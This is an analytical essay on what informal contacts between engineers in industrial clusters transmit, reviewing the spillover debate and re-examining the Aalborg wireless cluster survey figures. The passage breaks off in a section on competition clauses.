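# What informal contacts between engineers in industrial clusters actually transmit

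## The dispute over what engineers tell each other

An industrial cluster is a group of firms in related businesses located close together, such as the cutlers of Sheffield or the electronics firms of Silicon Valley. Engineers in a cluster tend to know people at nearby firms from their studies, earlier jobs or trade fairs, and they talk to each other about work. Economists and geographers have disagreed for decades about what they tell each other. If engineers share the methods their firms rely on to make money, this helps explain why rivals locate in the same few towns, and managers have reason to fear it. News of who is hiring would explain less and give managers no reason to intervene.

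Much of the disagreement depends on the definitions of a few terms. Dahl and Pedersen (2004), in *Knowledge flows through informal contacts in industrial clusters*, define an informal contact as a person at another firm in the cluster with whom an engineer has a social relationship outside any formal agreement between the two firms. A radio engineer who has lunch with a former colleague now working for a competitor has such a contact. If the two met to discuss a handset that their employers had contracted to develop together, that meeting would not count.

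A knowledge spillover is knowledge that one firm produces and another benefits from without fully paying for it. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, gives an example from American minimills, which are small steelworks that melt scrap. One minimill worked out how to roll a shape that no other minimill could, and for several years it earned an extra $140 a ton on it. It apparently lost this advantage when its own production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting. The technique was firm-specific knowledge, meaning knowledge of one firm's own products, projects or methods. General knowledge is knowledge that is useful across the industry, such as which mills are hiring, which customers pay late, or how to get a steady reading from a common instrument.

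Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people learn mainly by doing or by working together. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, gave the standard illustration in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Laboratories that tried to build a certain type of laser from written articles ended up with devices that looked right but would not lase. Working from the circuit diagram, they stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance too high. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

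What a conversation transmits depends on the listener as well as the speaker. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and they argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A remark about the pitch of a furnace roof is useful to an engineer who runs an electric furnace but not to one who designs antennas, however well the listener and speaker get on.

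### From Marshall to Silicon Valley

The belief that knowledge circulates freely among neighbours goes back to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall. He wrote in *Principles of Economics* that in a town where many people follow the same skilled trade, its mysteries "become no mysteries; but are as it were in the air", and children pick up many of them without noticing. In his account, tradesmen promptly discuss the merits of a new machine or process. When one man has an idea, others take it up and combine it with suggestions of their own, which leads to further ideas.

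Marshall gave no example of a particular idea that spread through such talk. He also gave two other reasons why an industry stays where it has settled. Subsidiary trades grow up nearby to supply tools and materials, and a town with many similar employers offers a constant market for skill, so workers and firms find each other easily. Both work through buying and hiring and don't require anyone to give away a secret. Modern economists kept all three reasons, and much of the later dispute is about how important talk is compared with the other two.

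Evidence of such talk came later, mostly from case studies. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen found that ironmasters in England's Cleveland district had published data on their furnaces and presented them to professional societies between 1850 and 1875. Others could build on these data, and furnaces became taller, the air blown into them hotter, and fuel bills lower. Allen called this collective invention. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian argued that Silicon Valley's local culture lets engineers from different firms discuss the details of their work, while the culture of the firms along Route 128 near Boston discourages it.

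Von Hippel argued that engineers give technical advice to engineers at competing firms because they expect advice in return later, a practice he called know-how trading. On his account, an engineer shares information that is useful but not crucial, and refuses when it seems vital to the employer's competitive position.

Allen's ironmasters are an imperfect precedent for high technology because, as Dahl and Pedersen note, collective invention fits industries whose firms spend little on developing new knowledge and find it nearly impossible to keep others out. Von Hippel also points out that the ironmasters may have kept their most valuable know-how out of print, or published it only once it no longer mattered, and a historian reading the published papers could hardly tell.

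### Breschi and Lissoni's objection

In 2001 the economists Stefano Breschi and Francesco Lissoni published two articles criticising this line of thought. *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Innovation Systems* (Breschi and Lissoni 2001), the general survey, sets out the usual argument in steps. Knowledge made in one firm or university somehow reaches other firms. It is a public good, so anyone who looks for it can have it, and one firm's use leaves just as much for others. Yet it is also tacit, so it passes only between people who meet face to face, and only nearby firms benefit.

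Breschi and Lissoni thought the part about tacitness was confused. They argued that engineers do write down and explain most technical knowledge, but outsiders can't follow it without a vocabulary that takes years of study and shared work to acquire. The people who have that vocabulary form what they call an epistemic community, a small circle of practitioners who share problems, jargon and trust, often across firms. A member who has moved to another continent can still follow the circle's conversations by telephone, while a neighbour outside it can overhear them and learn nothing. Geographic proximity therefore matters much less than the story requires. Breschi and Lissoni grant that people may have to work side by side in the early days of a technology, before its vocabulary has settled, but the circle can outlast the shared workplace. The laser fits this reading quite well, since the failed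 builders needed to visit the right laboratory, which they could have done without moving.

In the companion article, *Localised knowledge spillovers vs. innovative milieux*, Breschi and Lissoni (2001) argue that engineers share "small ideas", which they can disclose without endangering their employer's hold on more strategic knowledge. Former colleagues are good at judging what is safe to share, because each knows roughly what the other can ask for and what would get someone into trouble. Engineers talk openly to people from rival networks of firms but stay loyal to their own network, so they share generic knowledge and withhold specific knowledge.

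Breschi and Lissoni based the claim that engineers share small ideas on a few earlier studies, von Hippel's among them, and said themselves that it is difficult to generalise from these. Lissoni's own survey of machine builders around Brescia, who talk in small circles, also supports the claim. But the mill's sales department did not consider the rolling technique disclosed at the trade meeting a small idea, and was furious with the engineers for giving it away. Loyal people misjudge what a piece of information is worth, and one misjudgement can outweigh a hundred harmless favours. The claim is best read as a description of the usual case.

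Breschi and Lissoni argue that knowledge moves around clusters mainly through the market rather than through talk. Engineers change jobs, and firms commission research from universities, hire professors as consultants and recruit their students. Breschi and Lissoni cite a survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who asked corporate research managers to name academics who had helped with their new products and processes. The academics named most often had above-average private research funding, continuing consultancy ties to companies, and former students who had gone to work in the industry.

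Writers on clusters often count job moves as spillovers. Suppose an engineer leaves firm A for firm B and takes her knowledge with her. B gains the knowledge and pays for it in her salary, while A loses it unless she taught her colleagues before she left. Breschi and Lissoni insist that this transfer differs from adding to a common pool on which every firm in town can draw. The only thing they will call a local public good is information about who knows what and where that person works.

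One can accept most of this and still think they define spillover too narrowly. They reserve the word for knowledge that arrives outside any market. On the wider definition, a spillover occurs when the receiving firm pays less than the knowledge is worth, so B may well enjoy one when it hires her, since salaries seldom match the value of everything a person brings. They do not deny that knowledge flows draw firms together, but they object to using one label for a chat in a bar, a job offer and a consultancy contract, which a manager or a government would handle quite differently.

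### Why patent statistics do not settle it

Paul Krugman, the economist who revived interest in Marshall's reasons, doubted that anybody could test the talk at all, because knowledge flows leave no track. Others replied that they leave patents. The best-known attempt is Adam Jaffe's study of 1989, which related patents to research spending across American states. In outline the method fits an equation of this kind:

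log P = a + b · log I + c · log U

Here P is the number of patents from a state in a given field of technology, I is what companies there spend on research, and U is what universities there spend. If c is positive after controlling for the size of the state, then states with more university research produce more company patents than one would expect from corporate research spending alone. Jaffe found a positive c and interpreted it as a sign of local spillovers.

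Breschi and Lissoni object that a state is far too large for its inventors to be running into one another, and that a field as broad as "electronics, optics, and nuclear technology" lumps together people who could not follow each other's work. Later studies used metropolitan areas, and one of them found that university research raised innovation up to 75 miles away. That answers the objection about size, but not the deeper one, that the equation cannot show how knowledge spreads. If company patents rose with university research in three towns, the equation would give the same positive c for all three, even if professors chatted to engineers at the pub in the first, companies paid professors for help in the second, and companies hired the professors' students in the third. Jaffe himself warned that he had not modelled how spillovers take place.

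A study of biotechnology shows how much the missing information can matter. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and their co-authors found that biotechnology firms did better where star scientists at local universities published more. When they separated the articles that stars had written with company scientists from those written only with other academics, the second group lost nearly all its power to explain firms' performance. The advantage, which had looked like knowledge spreading to nearby firms, mostly belonged to firms that had a working arrangement with a star.

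Patent citations look more promising, since a citation seems to record that somebody learned something from an earlier patent. Jaffe and two colleagues showed in 1993 that firms cite research from nearby universities more often than research from similar universities elsewhere. But a firm may know the local university's work because it funded that work. Jaffe and others later surveyed inventors and found that they had known only a fraction of the documents their patents cited, since patent attorneys and examiners had added many of them. Most inventors had learned of the documents they did know only after filing. According to the survey, citations correlate with spillovers, but very noisily.

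Industrial news also travels quickly without informal contact. Companies take apart rivals' products, read their patents and go to the same trade fairs. Breschi and Lissoni cite research by Mansfield showing that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. To credit proximity, one would have to show that nearby companies learn sooner, and Breschi and Lissoni found nobody who had shown this.

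All of these methods infer conversations from their supposed effects. Asking the people who had them is more direct, but their answers can also mislead. Breschi and Lissoni warned against open interviews in particular, because stories about the open local culture now circulate among managers and engineers, and it is hard to separate those stories from experience. Dahl and Pedersen sent their questionnaire to the engineers themselves because, they argued, a manager cannot know the extent of the staff's private contacts and tends to report company policy.

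### Four questions to keep apart

A survey of engineers can still mislead if it doesn't separate whether an engineer knows someone at another firm in the cluster from whether the engineer learned anything usable from that person. The existence of a contact is the easiest thing to establish, and plenty of writing about clusters goes no further, treating a dense network of acquaintances as though it were a flow of technology. But an engineer may learn nothing usable from a contact, since people also keep up with old classmates because they like them.

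When engineers have learned something from a contact, researchers have to ask whether the knowledge was general or firm-specific, because Saxenian and her critics disagree on this point. The percentage who gained firm-specific knowledge depends on which engineers are counted. Suppose that 80 engineers in 100 have a contact, that 40 of those 80 learned something usable, and that 10 of those 40 learned something about another firm's new product. A study could report that a quarter of those who learned anything gained firm-specific knowledge, or that a tenth of all engineers did. Both figures are correct, but the first makes such knowledge seem much more widely shared.

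The value of the knowledge is the hardest to establish, partly because the recipient and the giver's employer may value it differently. Surveys usually ask the recipient. An engineer may rate highly a tip about a test instrument that did the giver's employer no harm, and see little value in a remark about a launch date that the employer would have paid to keep secret.

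## Aalborg: what wireless engineers said they learned

Dahl and Pedersen put all four questions, in some form, to engineers in and around Aalborg, the main city of North Jutland in Denmark, where about 35 firms worked on wireless communication equipment. In a 2003 working paper, they trace the industry to SP Radio, a consumer electronics maker that opened in Aalborg in 1948 and moved into radio equipment for fishing boats and other small vessels in the 1960s. Some of its engineers left in the early 1970s to start a maritime radio firm, and further firms split off from that one. A university opened in 1974 and supplied graduates. The cluster grew from a couple of hundred jobs in the 1970s to about 4,000 around 2000, by which time Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Siemens had set up research and development in the region.

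Two of the offshoots, Dancall and Cetelco, went into mobile phones. In 1988 they set up a joint company to develop a phone for GSM, the coming European standard, planning to each add their own features afterwards and compete. By 1992 they were among the first few firms in the world to present a GSM phone. The survey does not cover what their engineers told each other inside the joint company, because the two employers had agreed to share that information.

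By the 1990s, people in Aalborg usually attributed the cluster's growth to informal contacts between engineers. Gelsing and Brændgaard, who first mapped the cluster, had reported in 1988 that the firms had few formal links but that their technical staff kept in touch as they changed jobs. They borrowed test equipment and spare parts from other firms, and phoned former colleagues or fellow students when they were stuck on a small technical problem. They expected the favour back, and their managers disapproved. The explanation rested on interviews, often with managers, and the favours described were modest. Borrowing a signal generator may save someone a day, but that hardly explains how a remote region came to be early with GSM.

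### The survey of 2001

In November and December 2001 Dahl and Pedersen sent a questionnaire to firms in NorCOM, an association that included 25 of the cluster's 35 firms. The firms outside it were mostly small or new. Managers at 19 member firms agreed to recommend the questionnaire to their 791 engineers and computer scientists, and 346 (44%) replied. That was about a third of the engineers and computer scientists in the whole cluster, which a consultancy counted at roughly 1,000 the following year. The respondents' average age was 33, and three quarters worked mainly in research and development.

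Østergaard (2009), in *Knowledge flows through social networks in a cluster*, used the same replies and published the head counts behind many of the percentages. He is the Pedersen of the earlier paper, having since changed his name, so his article adds detail but is not an independent check. It also explains that the researchers promised anonymity partly to raise the response rate and partly to get the managers' permission. As a result, they could not tell which firm any reply came from.

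The managers' say over who took part may have skewed the results. Managers who discourage outside talk had more reason than most to decline. If the six who declined did so for that reason, the survey reached the more open firms and overstates how much people talk. They may equally have been too busy. The 445 engineers who did not reply may also have skewed the results, though the survey's subject probably had little effect on who answered. Dahl and Pedersen also asked about education, job changes, union membership and plans to start a firm, so an engineer with no outside contacts had as much to fill in as most.

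They first asked whether the engineer had informal contact with at least one employee of another firm in the cluster, and then whether the engineer had acquired knowledge through such contacts "that you take advantage of in your current job". Engineers who had could choose one or more of four descriptions of it: general knowledge, technical knowledge on standard equipment, technical knowledge on new products, and other. They then rated its value as high, medium or low.

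The phrase about the current job excludes a good deal of talk. Østergaard expected contacts to pass on plenty of social chat and rumours about firms, and wanted to separate these from knowledge that people apply. That is sensible, but it removes evidence for both sides of the dispute. Gossip and news of vacancies mostly drop out, so the survey understates how much of the talk is general. Some firm-specific knowledge drops out too. An antenna designer might learn exactly how a competitor solved a battery problem, which could be worth a lot to the designer's employer. A designer who never works on batteries could still honestly answer no.

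The question also doesn't specify a time period, so an engineer who gets help every week and one who picked up a single tip three years ago could both answer yes. No later question distinguishes between them.

### From 346 engineers to nine

Østergaard's published head counts show the results most clearly. The table gives each group as a share of all respondents and of those who had a contact.

| Engineers who | Number | Share of the 346 who replied | Share of the 260 with a contact |
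|---|---|---|---|
| had a contact at another firm in the cluster | 260 | 75% | 100% |
| learned something usable from a contact | 107 | 31% | 41% |
| named general knowledge | 85 | 25% | 33% |
| named technical knowledge on new products | 33 | 10% | 13% |
| named technical knowledge on standard equipment | 19 | 5% | 7% |
| named something else | 8 | 2% | 3% |
| rated the knowledge low | 38 | 11% | 15% |
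| rated the knowledge medium | 57 | 16% | 22% |
| rated the knowledge high | 9 | 3% | 3% |

Dahl and Pedersen report that 76% of the engineers knew someone at another firm in the cluster. This figure leaves out four people who skipped the question, but the share is still about three in four if they are counted. Most of the contacts were former colleagues or classmates.

The largest drop comes at the next step, where 153 of the 260 engineers with a contact did not report learning anything they could use in their jobs. Counting every acquaintance in Aalborg as a flow of technology would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

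That leaves 107 engineers who learned something usable. Dahl and Pedersen base their percentages for the kinds of knowledge on 104 of them, and the value ratings also add up to 104, so three people seem to have stopped answering. More than 80% of the 104 named general knowledge, and more than 30% named technical knowledge on new products. Neither Dahl and Pedersen nor Østergaard report how many named only general knowledge, but we can work out a range from the totals. Engineers ticked the other three kinds 60 times in total, so at most 60 of the 104 learned anything beyond general knowledge. At least 33 did, because 33 ticked new products. So between 44 and 71 engineers reported only general knowledge.

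The survey left engineers to interpret "general knowledge" for themselves. Dahl and Pedersen's example is news of job openings, and they offer some evidence that such news travels through contacts. Among engineers with an informal contact, 57% had heard of their current job mainly through people they knew, against 39% of those without one. This is suggestive, but the order of events is unclear. Someone who got a job through a friend will often still count that friend as a contact, and the job may have come before the contact, since the tip could have come from an employee of the new firm. News of openings also fits the question's wording poorly, because a tip about a vacancy helps an engineer get a job rather than do it.

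The 33 engineers who learned about new products matter most to the dispute. They make up almost a third of those who learned anything usable, about an eighth of those with a contact and just under a tenth of everyone who replied. If none of the engineers who did not reply had learned about new products, the share would be 4% of the 791 invited. That is a minimum, not an estimate, since there is no reason to think that those who did not reply learned nothing.

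### What the engineers thought it was worth

More than 60% of the engineers who learned something rated its value to their work as medium or high. Dahl and Pedersen stress this combined figure, equal to almost a fifth of the whole sample, and write that a significant proportion of engineers "greatly benefited" from their contacts.

The head counts make it hard to accept that a fifth of the engineers benefited greatly. Of the 66 engineers in that group, 57 chose medium and only nine, 2.6% of everyone who replied, chose high. Another 38 engineers chose low. With three options, the middle one also attracts people who found the knowledge handy and have no strong feelings about it. It would be fair to say that nine engineers benefited greatly.

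Each engineer gave a single rating for everything they had learned from their contacts. Neither paper matches these ratings with the kinds of knowledge, so the published figures do not show whether the nine high ratings came from people who had heard about new products. All 33 engineers who named new products could have rated what they learned as low, since 38 people did, or the 33 could include all nine who rated it high. The most interesting group, engineers who received specific knowledge and valued it highly, could therefore number anywhere from zero to nine.

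### Two readings of the same figures

Dahl and Pedersen hypothesized that engineers exchange firm-specific knowledge through informal contacts and that this knowledge is generally valuable to the recipient. They regarded both hypotheses as confirmed. In their view, the survey refutes critics such as Breschi and Lissoni, who expect loyal engineers to exchange only general knowledge of little value, and shows that contacts "cannot be neglected as a source of specific knowledge". They argue that information about new products is likely to be very specific to a firm, and that firms are likely to want to protect it from competitors.

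Dahl and Pedersen became a little more cautious between versions of their paper. In 2003 they called informal contacts an important source of knowledge for the cluster's engineers. A year later they called them *potentially* an important source and added a passage on limitations, noting that nobody had looked closely enough at what firms lose when staff talk to competitors.

A sceptic can accept all of their numbers. Most engineers learned nothing they could use. Those who did usually described it as general, many of them only as general, and hardly anyone thought it was worth a lot. This looks much like the exchange of small ideas that Breschi and Lissoni had described from earlier studies. The sceptic would add that the hypothesis about firm-specific knowledge is very easy to confirm, because it is only that such exchange happens. A handful of cases would be enough, and sceptics need not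 deny that people are sometimes indiscreet.

I think the sceptic is right about the typical conversation.

Even if a medium rating counts as valuable, the hypothesis that contacts generally supply valuable knowledge holds for only a fifth of the sample. But Dahl and Pedersen are right that specific knowledge moves too, and it does so more often than the word "indiscreet" suggests. Thirty-three of the 346 engineers in the sample had learned technical details of new products from a friend at another firm, which is too many to attribute to a few careless people. If the engineers who did not reply resembled those who did, which nobody knows, the same would have been true of nearly a hundred people in the cluster of 1,000.

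An economist who wants to explain why firms settle near each other needs to know what an ordinary engineer gains from contacts at neighbouring firms, and in Aalborg that seems to be a modest amount of mostly general help. This average is little comfort to a manager with one valuable secret, because a single well-placed listener is enough to lose it. The survey counts how many engineers heard something, which is a poor guide to the most damaging thing any of them heard.

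A comparison in Østergaard's article gives some support to Dahl and Pedersen. The questionnaire included parallel questions about informal contacts with researchers at Aalborg University. Of the 100 engineers with such a contact, 45 learned something usable, close to the 41% for contacts at other firms. General knowledge was again the most common answer, at 78%. But only seven of the 45 (16%) named technical knowledge on new products, about half the share among those who learned from other firms. If engineers had ticked that box for any talk about where the technology was heading, the share should have been higher for university contacts, since researchers know that subject well. Østergaard takes the difference as a sign that contacts at other firms supply applied knowledge specific to particular firms and to the industry. Seven people is a small number to base this on, and many of the engineers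 had both kinds of contact, but the difference is in the direction he suggests.

The same comparison gives less support to the idea that talk between firms is unusually valuable. Seven of the 45 engineers who learned from university researchers gave the knowledge a high rating, against nine of the 107 who learned from other firms. These numbers are again very small.

Østergaard's own conclusion from the replies is more cautious than the one he had published with Dahl. He stresses that 55 to 60% of the engineers with contacts acquire no usable knowledge from them, and concludes that knowledge does not spill over automatically, even within a small cluster with one core technology. He still holds that many engineers obtain useful knowledge and that some of it is specific. The share who learned from contacts was well above the share Lissoni had found among machine builders in Brescia.

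### What the questions could not catch

The case for firm-specific knowledge rests almost entirely on the survey answer "technical knowledge on new products", which doesn't specify whose products. An engineer might have ticked it after hearing about a phone that a competitor was still designing, which would be a leak. Another might have ticked it after a friend explained how a phone already in the shops worked, or passed on first impressions of a new measuring instrument that both firms had bought, and neither of those is a leak. Dahl and Pedersen write that such knowledge is "likely" to be something firms want to protect, but this is a guess about what the engineers had heard.

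The make-up of the cluster adds to the doubt, because by 2001 it included service providers, software companies and chipset designers as well as makers of phones and marine radios. A chipset designer who tells a phone engineer what the next chip will do may be helping to sell it. The researchers did not know where the contacts worked, so they cannot distinguish this from a conversation between two direct rivals. They also cannot say whether the 33 engineers were spread across all 19 firms or worked mostly in two or three where managers did not mind.

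The list of answers may also miss some of the most sensitive knowledge. The rolling technique that von Hippel's minimill lost would have had no obvious place on the Aalborg questionnaire, because it was a method and not a product. An engineer who had learned how another firm tested its radio circuits, or how it got its software to run on time, would have had to choose between general knowledge, standard equipment and other. Some of the 85 who ticked general knowledge may have done so because no other answer fit better. The count of 33 could therefore be too high, because new products are not always secret, or too low, because some secrets concern methods.

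Dahl and Pedersen asked people what they had received, whereas Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, asked 294 managers in the American steel industry whether they had given technical information to colleagues at other firms, and 83% had done so within a year. Dahl and Pedersen suggest that loyalty makes it easier to admit to receiving information than to giving it away. This favours their approach, particularly when replies are anonymous. Pedersen (2005), in *The Development Perspectives for the ICT Sector in North Jutland*, adds that a giver can hardly judge how useful the information is to the recipient. But the recipient can hardly judge what the information was worth to the firm it came from, or whether that firm's managers had cleared it for release, and concerns about leaks depend on both.

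The ratings also measure value to the engineer's own job, which may differ from value to the employer. A tip that saves one person a week of work may not make the product ship any sooner. Dahl and Pedersen acknowledge that they know little about the effect on firms' performance, and recommend that later surveys ask engineers to compare contacts with other sources, such as colleagues, technical journals and the internet. Without that comparison, a medium rating could mean that the contact was the only person who knew the answer, or that phoning was quicker than looking it up.

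The survey's questions about other firms covered only firms in the cluster. Engineers at Ericsson's or Nokia's local offices presumably also knew people in Sweden, Finland and Copenhagen, and some may have learned more from them than from anyone in Aalborg. The survey therefore shows that engineers in neighbouring firms exchange knowledge, but not that being nearby makes a difference. Østergaard recommends that future surveys also ask about contacts outside the cluster.

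The survey doesn't measure what the source firms lost. A firm might have lost an order because a competitor heard about a feature early, or lost nothing because the competitor was already working on the same thing. To find out, a researcher would have to follow a piece of knowledge from one named firm to another and see what happened to both. This was impossible because the questionnaire was anonymous, which had helped persuade managers to hand it out.

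## Aalborg: who had contacts and who gained from them

The Aalborg survey also gives some evidence on whether knowledge stays within small circles, as Breschi and Lissoni expect, because the researchers asked engineers who their contacts were and collected details of their careers.

### Colleagues, classmates and friends

Of the engineers with a contact at another firm, 66% kept in touch with former colleagues, 50% with former classmates and 47% with private friends, meaning people they saw outside work. Another 8% named someone else. Dahl and Pedersen let people choose more than one answer, and the shares add up to 171%, so many engineers had more than one kind of contact.

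Østergaard writes in his draft that 65% of the engineers with a contact knew former classmates, but his own table shows 130 out of 260, or 50%, the figure he had already published with Dahl. The 65% is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a repeat of the share for former colleagues, which is 65.8% in his table. The wrong figure would make the university seem to have produced as many ties as the workplace.

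Studying together produced many contacts. Just over half the respondents had studied at Aalborg University, which trained about half of Denmark's electronics engineers in the 1990s. Pedersen adds that its students learn by solving problems in groups, so classmates had often worked together before they had jobs. As engineers get older, former colleagues seem to replace former classmates among their contacts. The number of years since graduation correlates at −0.35 with knowing former classmates and +0.26 with knowing former colleagues (on a scale from −1 to 1).

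Organised events probably created few of these ties. NorCOM, the firms' association, held four meetings a year on technical and industry matters, but mainly managers and university researchers attended. The Danish Society of Engineers was also present in the region but dealt mostly with trade union business.

It is less clear whether friendship helps people share knowledge. Schrader found that friendship made no significant difference to whether American steel managers traded information. Pedersen contrasts this with Ingram and Roberts (2000), who found that Sydney hotels earned more when their managers were friends with the managers of competing hotels. Some of that gain may have come from friends competing less hard rather than from sharing knowledge.

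### Joint projects

One engineer in five (69 of the 346) had taken part in a formal project with another firm in the cluster. Of these, 36% had worked with a competitor, 29% with a customer and 25% with a supplier. A friendship that continued after the project counts as an informal contact. Dahl and Pedersen found that 87% of the engineers with a past project had an informal contact, compared with 73% of the others.

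Østergaard examined such differences with logistic regression, a method that relates a yes-or-no outcome to several traits at once, so that he could compare engineers who were alike in the other traits he measured. The equation has this form:

log (p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that an engineer answers yes, for instance to having learned something usable, and each x is a trait such as a past project or years since graduation. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a yes, and an odds ratio is the odds for people with a trait divided by the odds for people without it. In the raw figures above, the odds of having a contact are 87 to 13 (6.7) after a joint project and 73 to 27 (2.7) without one, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio hardly changes when Østergaard allows for education, experience, job and job changes. Because 87% is only about a fifth higher than 73%, an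 odds ratio of 2.5 does not mean that a contact is two and a half times as likely, although Østergaard sometimes writes as if odds ratios could be read that way.

The table shows his odds ratios for contacts at other firms and at the university. The joint projects are with other firms in one column and with the university in the other.

| Outcome | Trait | Other firms | University |
|---|---|---|---|
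| having a contact | past joint project | 2.57 | 2.74 |
| having a contact | degree from Aalborg University | 2.33 | 4.77 |
| learning something usable | past joint project | 2.30 | 3.83 |
| learning something usable | degree from Aalborg University | no significant effect | 2.75 |
| learning something usable | contact with former colleagues | 2.24 | 3.09 |
| learning something usable | contact with former classmates | 1.89 | 5.49 |
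| learning something usable | contact with private friends | 1.79 | 4.48 |

The correlation Østergaard publishes implies that about half of the engineers who had been on a joint project with another firm had learned something usable, compared with about a quarter of the others. His odds ratio of 2.3 fits this fairly well. He also reports a "marginal effect" of almost 9 percentage points, which looks too small. His coefficients match a coding in which yes is 1 and no is −1, so the 9 points would cover only half the difference between the two groups. The effect is somewhat smaller but still significant in a model that also includes education, experience, job and job changes.

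The odds ratios for colleagues, classmates and friends need careful reading because Østergaard ran the model on all 346 respondents, including the 86 who had no contact at another firm and so could not have learned anything from one. Everyone who knew a former colleague had a contact, which tends to raise that group's odds ratio. The ratio for joint projects is less affected, because the model already takes contact with colleagues, classmates and friends into account. The three ratios for contacts at other firms are also too close together, given their margins of error, to show that a former colleague is a better source than a classmate.

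The result for projects fits Breschi and Lissoni's account quite well. People who have built something together form the kind of circle they describe, and some of the most productive informal ties seem to have begun with a contract between firms.

It is unclear, though, whether the projects or the contacts came first. Østergaard points out that he asked about past projects and present contacts, but a present contact can easily predate a past project. Two friends may have brought their employers together, or firms may have picked their best-connected engineers for joint work. Some of the learning may also be a continuation of the project, as when an engineer phones a former partner about the radio they designed together and hears something that both employers had once agreed to share.

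### Job changes and experience

Engineers in Aalborg who changed jobs often were only slightly more likely to have a contact, even though every move leaves a group of colleagues behind. Dahl and Pedersen found that 78% of those with an above-average number of job changes had a contact, against 75% of those below the average. Østergaard divided the number of job changes by years since graduation, and this rate had no significant effect on whether engineers had a contact, whether they learned anything from it or how they valued what they learned. Several other measures he tried, such as the number of workplaces, made no difference either.

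This is surprising, because former colleagues are the most common kind of contact. Østergaard suggests that working on the same project creates a tie but having the same employer often doesn't, and that people may be wary of someone known for moving often. A simpler explanation is that when an engineer leaves for a neighbouring firm, the colleagues who stay behind gain a contact there without moving themselves. The 28% of respondents who had never changed workplace could therefore have had former colleagues at many other local firms.

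The results for experience depend on how it is measured. Dahl and Pedersen counted years spent in the cluster. Among engineers who had worked there for two years or less, 68% had a contact, compared with 82% of those who had been there longer. Newcomers with a contact were slightly less likely than longer-serving engineers with one to have learned something usable (37% against 43%), but chance could easily explain that difference. Of those who had learned something, half of the newcomers rated its value medium or high, compared with 71% of the others. Dahl and Pedersen conclude that engineers get better at knowing whom to ask.

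Østergaard counted years since graduation instead and found no significant effect on contacts with other firms, on learning from them or on the value of what engineers learned. The two results on contacts are compatible, because a designer who moved to Aalborg after ten years in Copenhagen has plenty of experience but may know nobody in town.

It is less clear which engineers gained from their contacts. Pedersen's thesis, which Østergaard wrote under his earlier name, includes a chapter based on a 2005 article with Dahl. Østergaard and Dahl also used years since graduation there, and in most versions of their model, engineers who had graduated earlier received more valuable knowledge. The effect weakens when they add job function and disappears when they add the job-change rate and competition clauses. Managers had been out of university longer than research engineers, so some of the apparent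 benefit of experience may come from being a manager.

Østergaard used experience as a stand-in for absorptive capacity and expected it to help, but he concedes that it may be a poor one here. Almost everyone in the sample had a higher technical education, and years since graduation do not measure whether an engineer understands the particular branch of radio technology a friend is talking about.

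### Research engineers and managers

Of the engineers who worked mainly in research and development, 76% had a contact at another firm, and 36% of those with a contact had learned something usable. Dahl and Pedersen report that 81% of engineers whose main job was management had a contact, and 55% of those had learned something usable. Production engineers were the least likely to have a contact (53%), but 56% of those who had one learned something usable. That 56% is probably five people out of nine, since only about 5% of the sample worked in production.

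Managers were more likely to gain from a contact, but most of the engineers who gained worked in research and development. The published shares imply that about 70 of those who gained worked in research and development and about 23 were managers.

Dahl and Pedersen attribute the managers' advantage to their careers. Many started in research, and they have since met more people, gone to more conferences and learned whom to ask. The survey also counted only knowledge usable in the current job, which probably contributed. A manager can use news that a supplier is in trouble or that another firm is hiring, while an engineer who designs filters mostly can't. Since most of what engineers learned was general, managers would report more learning even if both groups heard the same things.

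Østergaard found that research engineers were also less likely to receive high-value knowledge from other firms. He suggests that their problems are too specific to their own firm for an outsider to help much, and that they are too loyal to discuss the details with people at competing firms.

The finding is weaker than it sounds. His model places all 346 respondents on a four-step scale, from gaining no knowledge to gaining knowledge of high value, and only nine reached the top step. The lower score for research engineers therefore mostly reflects how many of them learned nothing, or nothing of much value. In the 2005 version of the model, which used the same survey with a slightly different set of variables, the effect has the same sign but is not statistically significant.

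His point about firm-specific problems would explain why research engineers can't use what their friends tell them. Loyalty would explain why engineers keep quiet, but the survey recorded what they received from others. Loyalty could explain why research engineers received little only if they mostly talk to other research engineers, who also keep quiet. That is plausible, but Østergaard did not know what jobs the contacts had.

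### Contacts at the university

Contacts with university researchers were much rarer than contacts with other firms. Of all respondents, 29% had a contact at the university and 13% had learned something usable from one, while 75% had a contact at another firm and 31% had learned something usable from one. Only 3% had a contact at the university but none at another firm, and 22% had neither.

Østergaard attributes the gap mainly to the university having fewer people. It had about 300 researchers in electronics, 50 to 60 of them at its centre for wireless communication, while the cluster's firms employed about 1,000 engineers. He had also expected contacts at other firms to be more useful, because engineers there do similar work and can answer routine questions. He could not confirm this, since engineers with a university contact learned from it about as often as those with a contact at another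 firm.

Many of the university contacts seem to date from the engineers' student days. Among the engineers who had one, 46% knew former classmates there, 42% private friends and only 23% former colleagues, which suggests that few people moved between the university and the firms. Engineers with an Aalborg degree had nearly five times the odds of having such a contact that other engineers had. The odds fell by about 7% with each year since graduation, so they would roughly halve in ten years. Østergaard thinks new graduates keep in touch with a supervisor or teacher, then lose contact as they get to know more people in industry.

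Joint projects were associated with a larger increase in informal contacts with the university than with other firms. Of the 46 engineers who had worked on a formal project with the university, 47% had an informal contact there, compared with about 26% of those who had not. For projects between firms, the shares were 87% and 73%. Østergaard compares the 47% with the 87% and suggests that researchers and firms drift apart because firms want results sooner. That comparison is unfair to the university, because contacts between firms were common even without a joint project.

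### Competition clauses

Of the engineers in the sample, 56 (16%) had a competition clause in their contract. Such a clause limits an employee's freedom to join a competitor or do similar work after leaving. Among engineers with a clause, 63% had a contact at another firm in the cluster, compared with 79% of those without one.

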